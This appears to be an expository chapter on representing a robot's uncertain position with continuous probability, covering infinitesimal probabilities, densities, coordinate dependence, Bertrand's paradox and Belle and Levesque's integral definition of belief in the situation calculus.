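*How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (Williamson, 2007) gives the best-known objection to infinitesimal probabilities. Somebody tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For this to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the later ones. So x is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads.

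Now suppose that somebody starts tossing another fair coin when the first coin is tossed for the second time. The new series is just like the first coin's whole series, except that it starts a second later. It is also just like the rest of the first coin's series, because the two run side by side. Williamson concludes that an unbroken run of heads has the same probability, x, in all three cases. If so, x equals half of x, so it must be 0, even if probabilities can be infinitesimal.

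Ruth Weintraub published a rebuttal of Williamson's argument in 2008. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, also rejects it, because the two events it compares differ in structure. "Every toss lands heads" is true of just one infinite sequence of results, while "Every toss from the second onwards lands heads" is true of two, because the first toss can land either way. Howson adds that restating the argument in terms of shifting the whole series by one toss does not fix it.

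Bottazzi and Katz object to how Williamson sets up the example. If the tosses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, removing the first leaves a series that matches the original. But one could model a vast number of tosses with an infinite hyperreal number N. Removing one toss then leaves N − 1, and the probability of an unbroken run doubles from 1/2ᴺ to 1/2ᴺ⁻¹. This avoids a contradiction, but makes the probability depend on when the series starts. Williamson assumes that the starting time makes no difference, an intuition many people would share.

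A robot that turns on the spot raises a similar problem. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (Pruss, 2020) gives the argument for points on a circle, and it also applies to a robot's heading. Suppose the robot has no information about which way it is facing. Then rotating a set of headings should not change how strongly the robot believes that its own heading is in the set.

1. Choose a turn that is an irrational fraction of a circle, such as √2/10 of a full turn, or about 50.9 degrees.
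2. Start from north and list the headings that the robot reaches by making this turn repeatedly: 0, 50.9, 101.8, 152.7 degrees and so on. No heading ever comes up twice. If it did, some whole number of these turns would equal a whole number of full circles, and the fraction would be rational.
3. Call the set of all these headings A, and turn the whole set once more. North moves to 50.9 degrees, 50.9 moves to 101.8, and so on. The turned set contains every heading in A except north.
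4. If turning a set does not change belief in it, the robot believes in A and in the turned set to the same degree. But belief in A is also the sum of belief in the turned set and belief in north. Belief in north must therefore be 0.

Regularity requires this belief to be positive, so regularity and invariance under rotation cannot both hold. The argument adds only two beliefs and does not assume that they are real numbers. Ordinary probability avoids the conflict because A is countable and so has probability 0 before and after the turn. An eighth of a turn causes no conflict either, because eight such turns bring the robot back to north, so the turn maps the set of eight headings to itself.

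A robot that keeps regularity therefore has to give up some symmetry. Bottazzi and Katz show that no infinitely fine grid gives beliefs that stay the same under every rotation, but some grids give beliefs that stay the same under every rotation through a rational fraction of a circle. Other grids give exactly equal belief to any two arcs of equal length, provided that each arc includes its first endpoint and not its last. Bottazzi and Katz argue that a physical spinner gives us no reason to demand invariance under all real angles, since the real numbers are themselves part of a mathematical model.

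Pruss answers that the losses look arbitrary. For an infinite collection of fair coins, regular hyperreal beliefs can stay the same when heads and tails are swapped on any chosen coins. But if the coins form a row endless in both directions, the beliefs must change when all the results move one place along, although this symmetry seems just as natural. Pruss counts this in favor of ordinary probability, but he acknowledges that infinitesimals could instead be seen as revealing difficulties with countable sets that do not show up in ordinary probability. For a robot with no information about its heading, symmetry seems more important than regularity. Without symmetry, an exact turn through an irrational fraction of a circle would slightly change the robot's beliefs about which way it is facing, although it has learned nothing about its heading.

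### Choosing an infinitesimal

Even if one accepts infinitesimal beliefs, it is hard to say which infinitesimal the robot should use. Alan Hájek and Easwaran object that no one can specify one particular system of hyperreal numbers, so any choice is arbitrary. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, thinks this claim goes too far but that a related problem remains. Multiplying the infinitesimal part of every belief by the same factor does not affect any decision based on expected value, even if it changes the robot's belief in "h = 5" from 1/N to 2/N. Nothing about the robot's behaviour or evidence would then show which belief it has.

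Bottazzi and Katz had already responded to these criticisms in 2020, in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*. They point to a hyperreal system that mathematicians can define explicitly. They also argue that Pruss's altered beliefs fall outside the class of functions to which hyperreal analysis applies. Once someone has chosen a grid, counting its points fixes every belief. In their 2025 paper they add that ordinary probability is not unique either, because there are many ways to extend it to sets with no length.

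This comparison favours ordinary probability more than they suggest. The extensions of ordinary probability all assign the same probabilities to intervals and exact positions, and differ only over sets like Vitali's H. But two hyperreal grids can assign different probabilities to "h = 5", the statement for which infinitesimals were supposed to provide a degree of belief. Easwaran argues more generally that hyperreals draw more distinctions than an agent's beliefs contain.

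The ratio between two infinitesimal beliefs can still be informative. Suppose the robot starts with uniform belief over an evenly spaced grid, and its sonar, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit, reads 5. After the reading, its beliefs in "h = 5" and "h = 8" are both infinitesimal, but the first is about 90 times the second. This ratio is an ordinary real number and doesn't depend on N. It can also be found without infinitesimals, by comparing the robot's beliefs in two equally short intervals around 5 and 8. As the intervals shrink, both beliefs approach 0, but their ratio approaches the same value.

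## What a probability density says and does not say

On the grids in the previous section, uniform belief in a single cell approaches 0 as the cells get narrower, but belief divided by the cell's width is .1 on every grid. This quotient is a *probability density*, an amount of probability per unit of length, and it can replace weights.

### From density to belief

A density is a function f that is never negative and whose integral over all positions is 1. The degree of belief that h lies between a and b is the integral of f from a to b, or the area under the graph of f between those two points. For uniform belief, f(x) is .1 from 2 to 12 and 0 everywhere else, so

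Bel(h ≤ 9) = ∫₂⁹ .1 dx = .1 × 7 = .7.

For an exact position such as h = 5, the integral runs from 5 to 5. The strip under the graph has no width, so Bel(h = 5) = 0.

A density does not have to be constant. If the robot has reason to expect it is close to the wall, its density might fall in a straight line from .2 at h = 2 to 0 at h = 12, which gives f(x) = (12 − x)/50. Its belief that h is at most 9 is then .91.

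The *cumulative distribution function* F describes the same belief without densities. F(x) is Bel(h ≤ x), so each of its values is a degree of belief. For uniform belief, F(x) = (x − 2)/10 between 2 and 12. Since F(9) is .7 and F(5) is .3, the belief that h lies between 5 and 9 is .4. Wherever F has a slope, that slope is the density. As Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) notes in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, two probability measures that agree on every interval agree on every event in the standard family, so F determines all the robot's beliefs about h. Every belief about a real quantity, even one with atoms, has such a function. If the robot is .3 sure that it is docked at h = 2, F jumps from 0 to .3 there, which no density can make it do.

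Densities are easy to confuse with beliefs. Belle and Levesque suggest that a theory could state the robot's uniform belief directly in terms of Bel, but their equation, Bel(2 ≤ h ≤ 12) = .1, gives the density where it should give the belief, which is 1. The corrected equation, Bel(2 ≤ h ≤ 12) = 1, still doesn't express uniform belief, because it also holds for the sloping density above. For that, the theory needs the cumulative distribution function: Bel(h ≤ x) = (x − 2)/10 for every x from 2 to 12.

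### Units, single points and ratios

A probability has no units, but a density does. Suppose the robot's belief is uniform over a stretch of floor 10 centimetres long. Its density is .1 per centimetre, which is the same as 10 per metre. A density can be more than 1 because it has to be multiplied by a length to give a probability. Here, the belief that the robot is in any given centimetre of the stretch is 10 × .01, or .1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a similar point about an urn with an unknown fraction of black balls. A uniform density of 1 over all fractions from 0 to 1 does not make an agent certain of any of them. A density can also grow without limit. If F(x) is the square root of (x − 2)/10, the density has no upper bound near h = 2, but the belief that h is within .1 of 2 is only .1.

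Changing a density at a single point does not change any belief, because every integral stays the same even if f(5) is raised from .1 to a million. The robot's beliefs therefore do not determine the value of f at any particular point. For this reason, Sassoli de Bianchi treats the probabilities of events as physically meaningful, but not the pointwise values of a density. When people say "the density at 5", they usually mean the value of the continuous version of f.

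The ratio of a continuous density's values at two points is the ratio of beliefs in equally short intervals around those points. The sloping density is .16 at h = 4 and .08 at h = 8, so the robot believes twice as strongly that it is within .05 of 4 as that it is within .05 of 8. The ratio does not compare beliefs in the exact positions, which are both zero. It also depends on how position is measured, because two intervals that are equally long on one scale may have different lengths on another.

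### Changing the coordinate

The robot could record y = 1/h instead of h. This is natural for a stereo camera, which calculates distance from how far an object shifts between two images, since that shift is proportional to 1/h. As h increases from 2 to 12, y falls from 1/2 to 1/12.

The new density is the slope of the cumulative distribution function of y. The statement "y is at most t" is true exactly when h is at least 1/t, so under uniform belief Bel(y ≤ t) = (12 − 1/t)/10. The density of y is therefore .1/y², which rises from .4 at y = 1/2 to 14.4 at y = 1/12. It is highest where h = 12, although the density of h is the same everywhere. The robot's beliefs have not changed. The statement "h is at most 9" is the same as "y is at least 1/9", and its degree of belief is .7 under either density. For y, this is the integral of .1/y² from 1/9 to 1/2, which is .1 × (9 − 2).

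The density changes because the new coordinate squeezes some parts of the range more than others:

| Stretch of floor | Belief | Length in h | Average density in h | Length in y | Average density in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h from 2 to 3 | .1 | 1 | .1 | .167 | .6 |
| h from 11 to 12 | .1 | 1 | .1 | .0076 | 13.2 |

In general, the new density is the old density multiplied by the rate at which the old coordinate changes with the new one, ignoring its sign. For y = 1/h this rate is 1/y². For a switch from metres to centimetres the rate is constant, so the numbers change but the graph keeps its shape.

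### The most probable position

Robot software often has to report a single position, and a common choice is the one with the highest density, called the *maximum a posteriori* or MAP estimate. This estimate can depend on whether the program stores h or 1/h. Under uniform belief, every value of h has the same density, but a program that stores 1/h would report that the robot is 12 units from the wall. The problem remains when the density has a clear peak. Suppose the robot starts with uniform belief over h and its sonar, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, reads 5. The density of h then peaks at 5, but the density of 1/h peaks where h is about 5.37.

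*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) discusses the same change to the reciprocal, and adds that a suitable change of coordinate can move the MAP estimate to any chosen value, whatever the data. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls this dependence on the coordinate very unnatural, because there is typically no good reason for it. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) regards it as a subtle issue that goes away in practice once one divides the range into meaningful cells.

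Dividing the range into cells helps only if the task determines their size. With cells of equal width in h, the cell with the highest belief is near 5, but with narrow cells of equal width in 1/h, it is near 5.37. Suppose the robot has to reach for a socket, and its arm can tolerate an error of .05 units either way. The program then needs to find the interval of width .1 with the highest belief, which is centred on 5 whichever coordinate the program uses.

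Among other summaries, the mean moves when the coordinate changes from h to y = 1/h, but the median does not. The median of the uniform belief is h = 7, and the median of y is 1/7, which is the same place. The mean of h is also 7, but the mean of y is about 0.179, which corresponds to a distance of 5.58.

### Uniform in which quantity?

Gammelli and colleagues recommend starting a robot's position estimate from a uniform distribution when no prior information is available. The usual justification is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour any. With ten candidate positions, each gets a probability of .1. When position is continuous, the probabilities depend on which coordinate the distribution is uniform in. If a robot knows only that its distance h from the wall is between 2 and 12 units, a distribution uniform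 in h gives a probability of .7 that h is at most 9, while one uniform in 1/h gives .93. The robot has no obvious reason to prefer either distribution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* presents a well-known version of this problem, adapted from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if side length is uniformly distributed, 1/4 if face area is, and 1/8 if volume is, although all three quantities describe the same cubes.

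Joseph Bertrand had raised the problem in the 1880s by asking how probable it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are uniform on the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. Shackel explains in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the principle cannot assign probabilities to the points of a continuum one at a time. It can only give equal probability to sets of equal size, so someone must first choose a measure of size. Using finitely many options does not avoid the problem. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) restates it with finite sets of chords, and the robot's designer would likewise have to choose between a grid evenly spaced in h and one evenly spaced in 1/h.

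Louis Marinoff replies that Bertrand's question is ambiguous, because each way of producing a chord poses a separate problem with its own answer. Similarly, if somebody puts the robot down at a random point along a track, its belief should be uniform in h. Van Fraassen objects that if the problem has to specify what is uniform, the principle of indifference is no longer needed. Shackel adds that the principle was supposed to handle ignorance, including ignorance of how a chord was produced.

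Edwin Jaynes argues from symmetry that, because Bertrand does not specify the circle's size or position, the answer should not depend on them. This requirement leads to 1/2. Shackel replies that the requirement suits straws thrown onto a floor, where one straw can cross several circles, but that Bertrand's question does not link the chords of different circles. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) also concludes that the result depends on how one selects the chords.

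If the unit of length should not matter, belief should depend only on ratios of distances, which makes the density of h proportional to 1/h. The belief that h is at most 9 is then .84, and the same reasoning applied to 1/h gives the same answer. But the robot could also measure its distance from a dock 2 units from the wall. That distance ranges from 0 to 10, and a density proportional to its reciprocal has an infinite integral over that range. This symmetry argument therefore works only after someone has chosen the point from which to measure distance.

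Sassoli de Bianchi and Diederik Aerts proposed in 2014 to average over every possible way of choosing at random. Shackel objected that there are many ways to take such an average, so the same paradox arises in choosing among them. In the 2026 reply, Sassoli de Bianchi proves that the average is always uniform, whichever averaging method is used, as long as swapping cells of equal length leaves the method unchanged. For example, if we average all the rearrangements of any density over ten cells, each cell ends up with a tenth of the probability. But the cells must have equal lengths in some coordinate, so the robot's belief that h is at most 9 is still .7 or .93, depending on the coordinate. Sassoli de Bianchi accepts this, and proves that averaging alone cannot supply the lengths, which have to come from a physical model of the situation. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) likewise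 concludes that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing".

Another suggestion is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that this handles the chords no better and creates a new paradox.

*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2025) gives the principle of indifference a precise logical form that requires much less. This version treats two possibilities alike only if exchanging their names leaves all the background information unchanged. If all we know about a number is that it lies between 0 and 1, every distribution satisfies the principle, because different numbers have different arithmetical properties. For a point on a rod with interchangeable ends, the principle requires only that the distribution stay the same when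 the rod is turned end to end. The robot's range lacks even this symmetry because it has a wall at one end.

Some critics conclude that an ignorant agent should not have a precise degree of belief. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) reports John Norton's argument that a uniform distribution does not represent ignorance. Such a distribution commits the robot to the substantial claim that it is three times as likely to be in a stretch of 3 units as in a stretch of 1 unit. The axioms of the situation calculus can leave open the choice between a distribution uniform in h and one uniform in 1/h, just as they can for two discrete distributions. The robot's degree of belief that h is at most 9 is then either .7 or .93. Shackel's 2024 book, *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*, instead restricts the cases to which the principle applies.

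Ignorance alone therefore does not determine the robot's density. A uniform starting belief is an assumption, and the robot's designer should state which quantity the belief is uniform in. The assumption matters less as evidence accumulates. If the robot starts with uniform belief in 1/h instead of h, a single sonar reading of 5 puts the peak of its density over h at about 4.56 instead of 5. After a hundred independent readings that average 5, the peaks from the two starting beliefs are only about .004 units apart.

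### Position and heading together

A robot on a floor has a *pose*, made up of two position coordinates and a heading. A *joint density* covers all three at once, and belief in a region of poses is its integral over that region. Belle and Levesque give their robot a second coordinate v, its distance from a line at right angles to the wall. They let h be uniform between 2 and 12, and v independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. Suppose that the heading is also independent and uniform over 360 degrees. The joint density is then the product

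.1 × (density of the bell curve at v) × 1/360.

The density's unit is probability per square unit of floor per degree. The robot's belief that h is at most 9 is .7, its belief that v is within 4 units of 0 is about .68, and its belief that it is facing within 45 degrees of the wall's direction is .25. Because the three quantities are independent, its belief that all three statements are true is the product of these beliefs, about .12.

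Integrating the joint density over every v and every heading gives the density of h alone, called the *marginal density* of h, which is again .1. The probability of any exact pose is 0, so Gammelli and colleagues' definition of a joint distribution as the probability that two variables take specific values simultaneously is correct only for discrete variables.

A joint density can be uniform when its marginal densities are not. Suppose the robot could be anywhere in a round room with a radius of 5 units, with equal belief in equal areas. The joint density is 1/(25π), or about .013 per square unit. The marginal density of its east–west position is about .127 per unit in the middle of the room and falls to 0 at the east and west ends, because the north–south distance across the room is greatest in the middle and shrinks to 0 at those ends.

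### Densities relative to a measure

Suppose a program stores the robot's position in the round room as a distance r and a direction from the centre. The density per unit of r and per radian is r/(25π), which is highest at the walls because the same small steps in r and direction enclose more floor there. *Statistical Disaggregation* (2025) therefore treats the factor r as part of the measure of area. The density per square unit of floor is 1/(25π) in either coordinate system.

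A density is defined relative to a *reference measure*, a rule that gives the size of each set, such as its length or area. Integrating the density over an event with respect to this measure gives the event's probability. Johann Radon and Otto Nikodym proved that such a density exists if every set of size 0 also has probability 0 and the whole space divides into countably many pieces of finite size. Any two such densities differ only on a set of size 0.

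The weights of the discrete model are a special case of a density. If the size of a set is the number of candidates in it, each of the ten candidates from 2 to 11 has a density of .1 per candidate. For the whole interval from 2 to 12, counting fails the theorem's second condition because countably many finite sets cannot cover the interval, and uniform belief has no density relative to counting. This is another way of saying that no assignment of weights to exact positions can represent uniform belief.

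*An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) points out that Bertrand's paradox also arises because "uniform" depends on a reference measure. To find the most probable position, *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* and *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) propose fixing a geometry and taking all densities relative to it. If the robot at the wall always takes densities relative to length along the floor, its estimate after a reading of 5 is 5, even if its program stores 1/h. The measure must still be chosen, but the choice is now explicit. For a planar pose, area multiplied by angle is a natural choice because moving or turning the coordinate frame leaves it unchanged.

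Some beliefs have no density relative to length. The simplest case is a belief with an atom, which is a single point with positive probability. A point has length 0, so any density gives it probability 0. A density can approximate an atom of probability .3 with a spike .001 units wide and 300 high, but the exact point still gets 0. Other beliefs have neither atoms nor a density. One example comes from removing the middle third of the interval from 2 to 12, giving half the probability to each remaining piece, and repeating this inside every piece forever. The remaining length shrinks to 0 and each point has probability 0, but the total probability stays 1.

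A more practical example is a robot that runs on a straight rail, so that v is always half of h. If h is uniform between 2 and 12, it has a density of .1, and v has a density of .2 between 1 and 6. A robot with uniform belief over the 10 by 5 rectangle covering these ranges would have the same marginal densities. But the robot on the rail has no joint density per square unit of floor, because all its belief lies on a line, which has no area. Its designer can instead use length along the rail as the reference measure. The rail is about 11.2 units long between the ends of the range, so the density is about .089 per unit of rail.

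## Defining belief as an integral over state values

An integral runs over numbers, such as the robot's distance h from the wall. The discrete model of Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque adds up weights over situations, which are histories rather than numbers. In their continuous model, Belle and Levesque therefore first rewrite the sum to run over the values of fluents such as h, then replace it with an integral.

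### The trouble with integrating over situations

To integrate a density over distances from 2 to 12, we cut the interval into short pieces, multiply the length of each piece by the height of the density there, and add up the results. This works because distances have an order and intervals of distances have lengths. In the situation calculus, every situation develops from a starting situation through a series of actions, but situations have no such order or lengths. The axioms don't define how far apart two starting situations are, how large a set of them is, or how many exist. A theory might have one starting situation in which h is 5, or a thousand, or none. Belle and Levesque conclude that integrating over the space of situations "makes little sense".

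Mathematicians can define probability measures on sets whose members are not numbers, and some later logics do this for possible worlds. Belle and Levesque chose a simpler method that needs only ordinary calculus.

### Grouping situations by their values

Suppose a theory has n fluents, f₁ to fₙ, each with finitely many possible values and the situation as its only argument. A *vector of values* x = (x₁, …, xₙ) gives one value for each fluent. If the fluents are the robot's distance h from the wall and its sideways position v, the vector (5, −1) describes a robot 5 units from the wall and 1 unit to one side of the centre line.

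The numerator of Bel(φ, s) is the total weight of all the situations where φ holds. We can calculate it by grouping these situations by their vector of state values, adding up the weights in each group, and then adding up the subtotals. Every situation has exactly one such vector, so this counts each weight once. The outer sum now runs over vectors of numbers, but each subtotal is still a sum over situations.

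### One starting situation for each vector

To remove the inner sum, Belle and Levesque add an axiom that they call P3. It comes from a 1998 version of the situation calculus by Levesque, Pirri and Reiter, and it has two parts:

- for every vector of values x, there is a starting situation in which f₁ has the value x₁, f₂ has the value x₂, and so on;
- if two starting situations agree on the value of every fluent, they are the same situation.

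The first part guarantees that every vector has a starting situation, even if the robot has ruled that vector out. For example, there is a starting situation in which h is 13, but its weight is 0. The second part guarantees that each vector has only one starting situation. Without it, a theory could have three starting situations in which h is 5 and only one in which h is 6. If each situation had a weight of .1, the robot would believe "h = 5" three times as strongly as "h = 6", although the axiom for the weights gives both distances the same weight.

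We write ιₓ for the one starting situation with the values x. Before any action has occurred, the numerator of Bel is the sum of p(ιₓ, S₀) over all vectors x for which φ holds in ιₓ.

Belle and Levesque acknowledge that the discrete model did not need to fix the space of situations this way, but they consider the addition very reasonable. It requires the designer to represent every relevant difference with a fluent. If the floor may be wet or dry, and the robot slips on a wet floor, the theory needs a fluent for wetness, because P3 does not allow two different starting situations to have the same fluent values.

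### Replaying the history

After the robot acts, its current position may no longer identify a single situation. Suppose h is 3 in one starting situation and 4 in another, and the robot tries to move 4 units towards the wall. The wall stops it, so h is 0 in both resulting situations. These situations are still distinct because they have different pasts, but every fluent now has the same value in both. P3 therefore cannot hold for later situations, and a sum that counted only one situation per vector of current values would lose some of the weight.

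Belle and Levesque solve this by labelling each later situation with its *starting* values. Let α be the list of actions that have occurred, and let do(α, s) be the situation that results from doing them in order from s. For each vector x, we start from ιₓ and use the successor state axioms to work out what holds in do(α, ιₓ). If φ holds there, we add that situation's weight to the total.

The ten candidates from 2 to 11 each have a weight of .1. If the robot tries to move 4 units towards the wall, the candidates that started at 2, 3 and 4 all end at 0, and the others end at 1 to 7. Belief in "h = 0" is therefore .3. Belief in "h is at most 3" is .6, because the six candidates that started at 2 to 7 end at 3 or less.

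Replaying the history also gives the right answers for statements about the past. Consider the statement, after the same move, that "before the last action, the robot was more than 3 units from the wall". It is false for the candidate that started at 3 and true for the one that started at 4, but h is now 0 in both, so the degree of belief can't be calculated from the current value of h alone. Eight of the ten candidates satisfy the statement, so the robot believes it to degree .8.

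Belle and Levesque prove that when each fluent has finitely many possible values, the new definition gives the same degree of belief as the old one for every statement and every list of actions. The proof relies on the rule for updating weights, which gives a positive weight only to situations with the same history of actions as the actual one. These are exactly the situations do(α, ιₓ), and by P3 there is one for each vector, so the two sums contain the same positive terms.

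The new definition covers only situations whose actions we can list explicitly. Under the old one, Bel(φ, s) made sense even for an unspecified situation s, so we could assert in a theory that there is some situation in which the robot is almost sure where it is. The new definition is still enough for *projection*, the task of working out what will hold after a given series of actions.

### Replacing the sum with an integral

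Now let h be any real number. The theory describes the robot's starting belief with the axiom

p(ι, S₀) = .1 if 2 ≤ h(ι) ≤ 12, and 0 otherwise.

Belle and Levesque (2013), in *Reasoning about Probabilities in Dynamic Systems using Goal Regression*, set this beside the discrete axiom, in which p is .1 if h is one of the whole numbers from 2 to 11. The two look almost the same, but .1 is a weight in the discrete axiom and a density in the continuous one. The definition of belief becomes

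Bel(φ, do(α, S₀)) = (1/γ) ∫ P(x, φ, do(α, S₀)) dx,

where P(x, φ, do(α, S₀)) = p(do(α, ιₓ), do(α, S₀)) if φ holds in do(α, ιₓ), and 0 otherwise.

The symbols have these meanings:

- φ is the statement whose degree of belief we want.
- S₀ is the actual starting situation, α is the list of actions and sensor readings so far, and do(α, S₀) is the actual situation now.
- x is a vector of starting values. The integral runs over all real values of each fluent, so with two fluents it is a double integral.
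- ιₓ is the starting situation with the values x, and do(α, ιₓ) is the situation it leads to after the actions in α.
- p(do(α, ιₓ), do(α, S₀)) is the density of that candidate. It equals the candidate's starting density multiplied by the likelihood of each action in α.
- P equals this density for candidates where φ holds and 0 for all the others, so the integral leaves out every candidate where φ is false.
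- γ is the normaliser, which is the same integral with φ replaced by a statement that is always true. If γ is 0, belief has no value.

When a theory mixes continuous and discrete fluents, we integrate over the continuous values and sum over the discrete ones. In another of Belle and Levesque's examples, the robot faces a wall with a window. Its distance h is uniform between 10 and 12, and the window is open with probability .6, independently of h. The density is .5 × .6 for candidates with the window open and .5 × .4 for those with it closed. Belief that the window is closed is the integral of .5 × .4 from 10 to 12, which is .4. Belief that the window is open and h is at most 11 is .5 × .6 × 1, or .3.

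The rest of the discrete model carries over, including the successor state axioms and the rule that multiplies the old value of p by the likelihood of an action. The designer does not have to write a rule for how the density changes shape. If the robot's movements are unreliable, the definition needs another integral over the distances the wheels may have covered.

Because p is now a density, it also depends on the coordinate. If the designer replaces the fluent h with 1/h, the axiom for p has to change too, even though the candidate positions on the floor are the same.

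Belle and Levesque's equivalence proof covers only the discrete case. No such proof is possible for a continuous h, because the old definition gives no value for the integral to match. The continuous definition is supported instead by its derivation from the discrete one, its results in examples, and a theorem. The theorem shows that the definition agrees with Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for learning from evidence, when a sensor's errors depend only on the quantity it measures.

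### A robot with two coordinates

Belle and Levesque's main example uses the robot's joint belief about h and v from the previous section. The axiom for this starting density is

p(ι, S₀) = .1 × N(v(ι); 0, 16) if 2 ≤ h(ι) ≤ 12, and 0 otherwise,

where N(v; 0, 16) is the height at v of the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 16. The robot has not acted yet, so α is empty and there is no history to replay. The normaliser is 1, because .1 integrates to 1 over the 10 units of h and the bell curve integrates to 1 over all values of v.

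The robot's degree of belief that the wall is exactly 3, 4 or 7 units away is 0. The function P is positive only where x₁, the value of h, is 3, 4 or 7. These points form three parallel lines in the plane of possible positions, and the density is positive along all three. But for any fixed v, the integral over h covers just three points and is therefore 0, so the double integral is 0 too.

**The wall is at most 9 units away.** The integral over h now runs from 2 to 9, and v can have any value:

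Bel(h ≤ 9, S₀) = ∫ ∫₂⁹ .1 × N(x₂; 0, 16) dx₁ dx₂ = .7.

The inner integral is .7 times the height of the bell curve at x₂, and integrating over x₂ leaves .7, the same answer as for h alone.

**The distance h is greater than 7v.** This statement links the two coordinates. It is true on one side of a sloping line through the plane, and Belle and Levesque (2014), in *Robot Location Estimation in the Situation Calculus*, write the integral over that region as

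Bel(h > 7v, S₀) = ∫₂¹² ∫ .1 × N(x₂; 0, 16) dx₂ dx₁,

where the inner integral covers every x₂ below x₁/7. If h is 2, the statement is true when v is below about .29, which has a probability of about .53. If h is 12, it is true when v is below about 1.71, which has a probability of about .67. Averaged over all values of h from 2 to 12, the probability is about .6.

The quantity h − 7v does not follow any well-known distribution, but the calculation does not require a formula for its density. A statement only has to be true or false for each candidate for the definition to determine how strongly the robot believes it, provided the integral exists.

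### Leaving the starting belief open

Standard methods for tracking a robot's position, such as the Kalman filter, start from one particular distribution. The axioms of the continuous model, like those of the discrete one, can leave the choice of distribution open. Suppose the designer knows only that one of two axioms is correct: either h is uniform between 2 and 12, or h is uniform between 10 and 12. The theory can join the two with "or". It then implies the following:

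| Statement | If h is uniform from 2 to 12 | If h is uniform from 10 to 12 | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| h > 1 | 1 | 1 | belief is 1 |
| h ≤ 11 | .9 | .5 | belief is .9 or .5 |
| h ≤ 9 | .7 | 0 | belief is .7 or 0 |

Joining two distributions with "or" is different from averaging them. An equal mixture of the two is a single distribution under which the robot believes "h is at most 9" to degree .35, a value that the theory with "or" rules out. Forming a mixture also requires the designer to decide how probable each candidate distribution is, but using "or" does not.

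The disadvantage of "or" is that sensor readings cannot favour one candidate distribution over the other. Suppose the sonar returns a long series of readings near 5. Under the mixture, almost all of the robot's belief moves to positions near 5. The theory with "or" still allows the robot to be certain that h is at least 10, because the second axiom gives every smaller distance a density of 0, which no reading can change.

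The theory can also allow infinitely many starting distributions. Belle points out that the axiom for p may contain existential quantifiers, which assert that something exists without identifying it. For example, the axiom might say that h is uniform between 2 and c, for some c from 4 to 12. Belief that h is at most 9 is then 1 if c is 9 or less, and 7/(c − 2) if c is larger. The theory implies that this belief is at least .7 but does not determine its exact value.

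Belle and Levesque also suggest expressing ignorance by giving a weight of 1 to every starting situation in which h is 2 or 3. They say that this leaves open which value is more likely, which is true in the original discrete model because the number of starting situations with each value is unknown. But P3 makes these numbers equal, so with equal weights the robot believes each value to degree .5. If a theory includes P3, the designer needs "or" or a quantifier to leave the belief open.

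Designers can also make a mistake when they want to leave belief about one of the fluents open. Suppose the theory has both h and v, and its axiom sets p to .1 whenever h is between 2 and 12, without mentioning v. The density is then constant along an infinitely long strip of floor, so the normaliser is infinite and belief is undefined. To leave belief about v open, the designer can instead state only what the robot believes about h, with the sentence Bel(h ≤ x, S₀) = (x − 2)/10 for every x from 2 to 12. The robot's belief that h is at most 9 is then .7, but its belief that h is greater than 7v could be anything from 0 to 1.

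Belle and Levesque's attempt to specify the belief this way contains the slip mentioned in the previous section, Bel(2 ≤ h ≤ 12, S₀) = .1. They also give a belief of 0 to "h is at most 2 or at least 12". The two sentences contradict each other, because belief in a statement and belief in its negation must add up to 1, and a contradictory theory implies every statement. Changing .1 to 1 removes the contradiction but does not make the belief uniform.

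Some probabilistic methods also allow partial information. Credal networks, for instance, use sets of distributions instead of a single one. Belle and Levesque reply that these allow only certain kinds of partial specification, whereas their own theories allow any constraint the logic can express.

### Limits on the fluents

The definition needs a finite list of fluents, because it integrates or sums over each of them in turn. A fluent can have an argument besides the situation if that argument has finitely many possible values. For example, the robot's distance from each of five boxes counts as five separate fluents. But a fluent for the temperature at every point of the floor would require a joint distribution over infinitely many quantities. Belle and Levesque (2014) say they have "as yet no good ideas" about how to handle this. Later logics remove the limit by putting measures on possible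 worlds. *A Logic of Only-Believing over Arbitrary Probability Distributions* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for a world without actions, and *Concerning Measures in a First-order Logic with Actions and Meta-beliefs* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) does it for a world with actions.

The fluents must also be able to vary separately. For the robot on a straight rail, v is always half of h, but P3 still requires a starting situation for every pair of values, including pairs that are not on the rail. The rail has no area, so the double integral is 0 and belief is undefined. The designer can avoid this by keeping h as the only fluent and writing h/2 in place of v.

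A starting belief with an atom causes a similar difficulty, because it has no density for p to express.

### Limits of the Riemann integral

Belle and Levesque express the integral as a logical formula about sums and limits instead of adding it to their logic as a new symbol, so statements about belief remain ordinary sentences of the language. The formula follows the *Riemann integral*, the kind usually taught first in calculus. To integrate a function from 2 to 12, we cut the interval into strips, choose a point in each strip, multiply the function's value there by the strip's width, and add up the results. The integral exists if the total approaches the same number as the strips get narrower, whichever points we choose.

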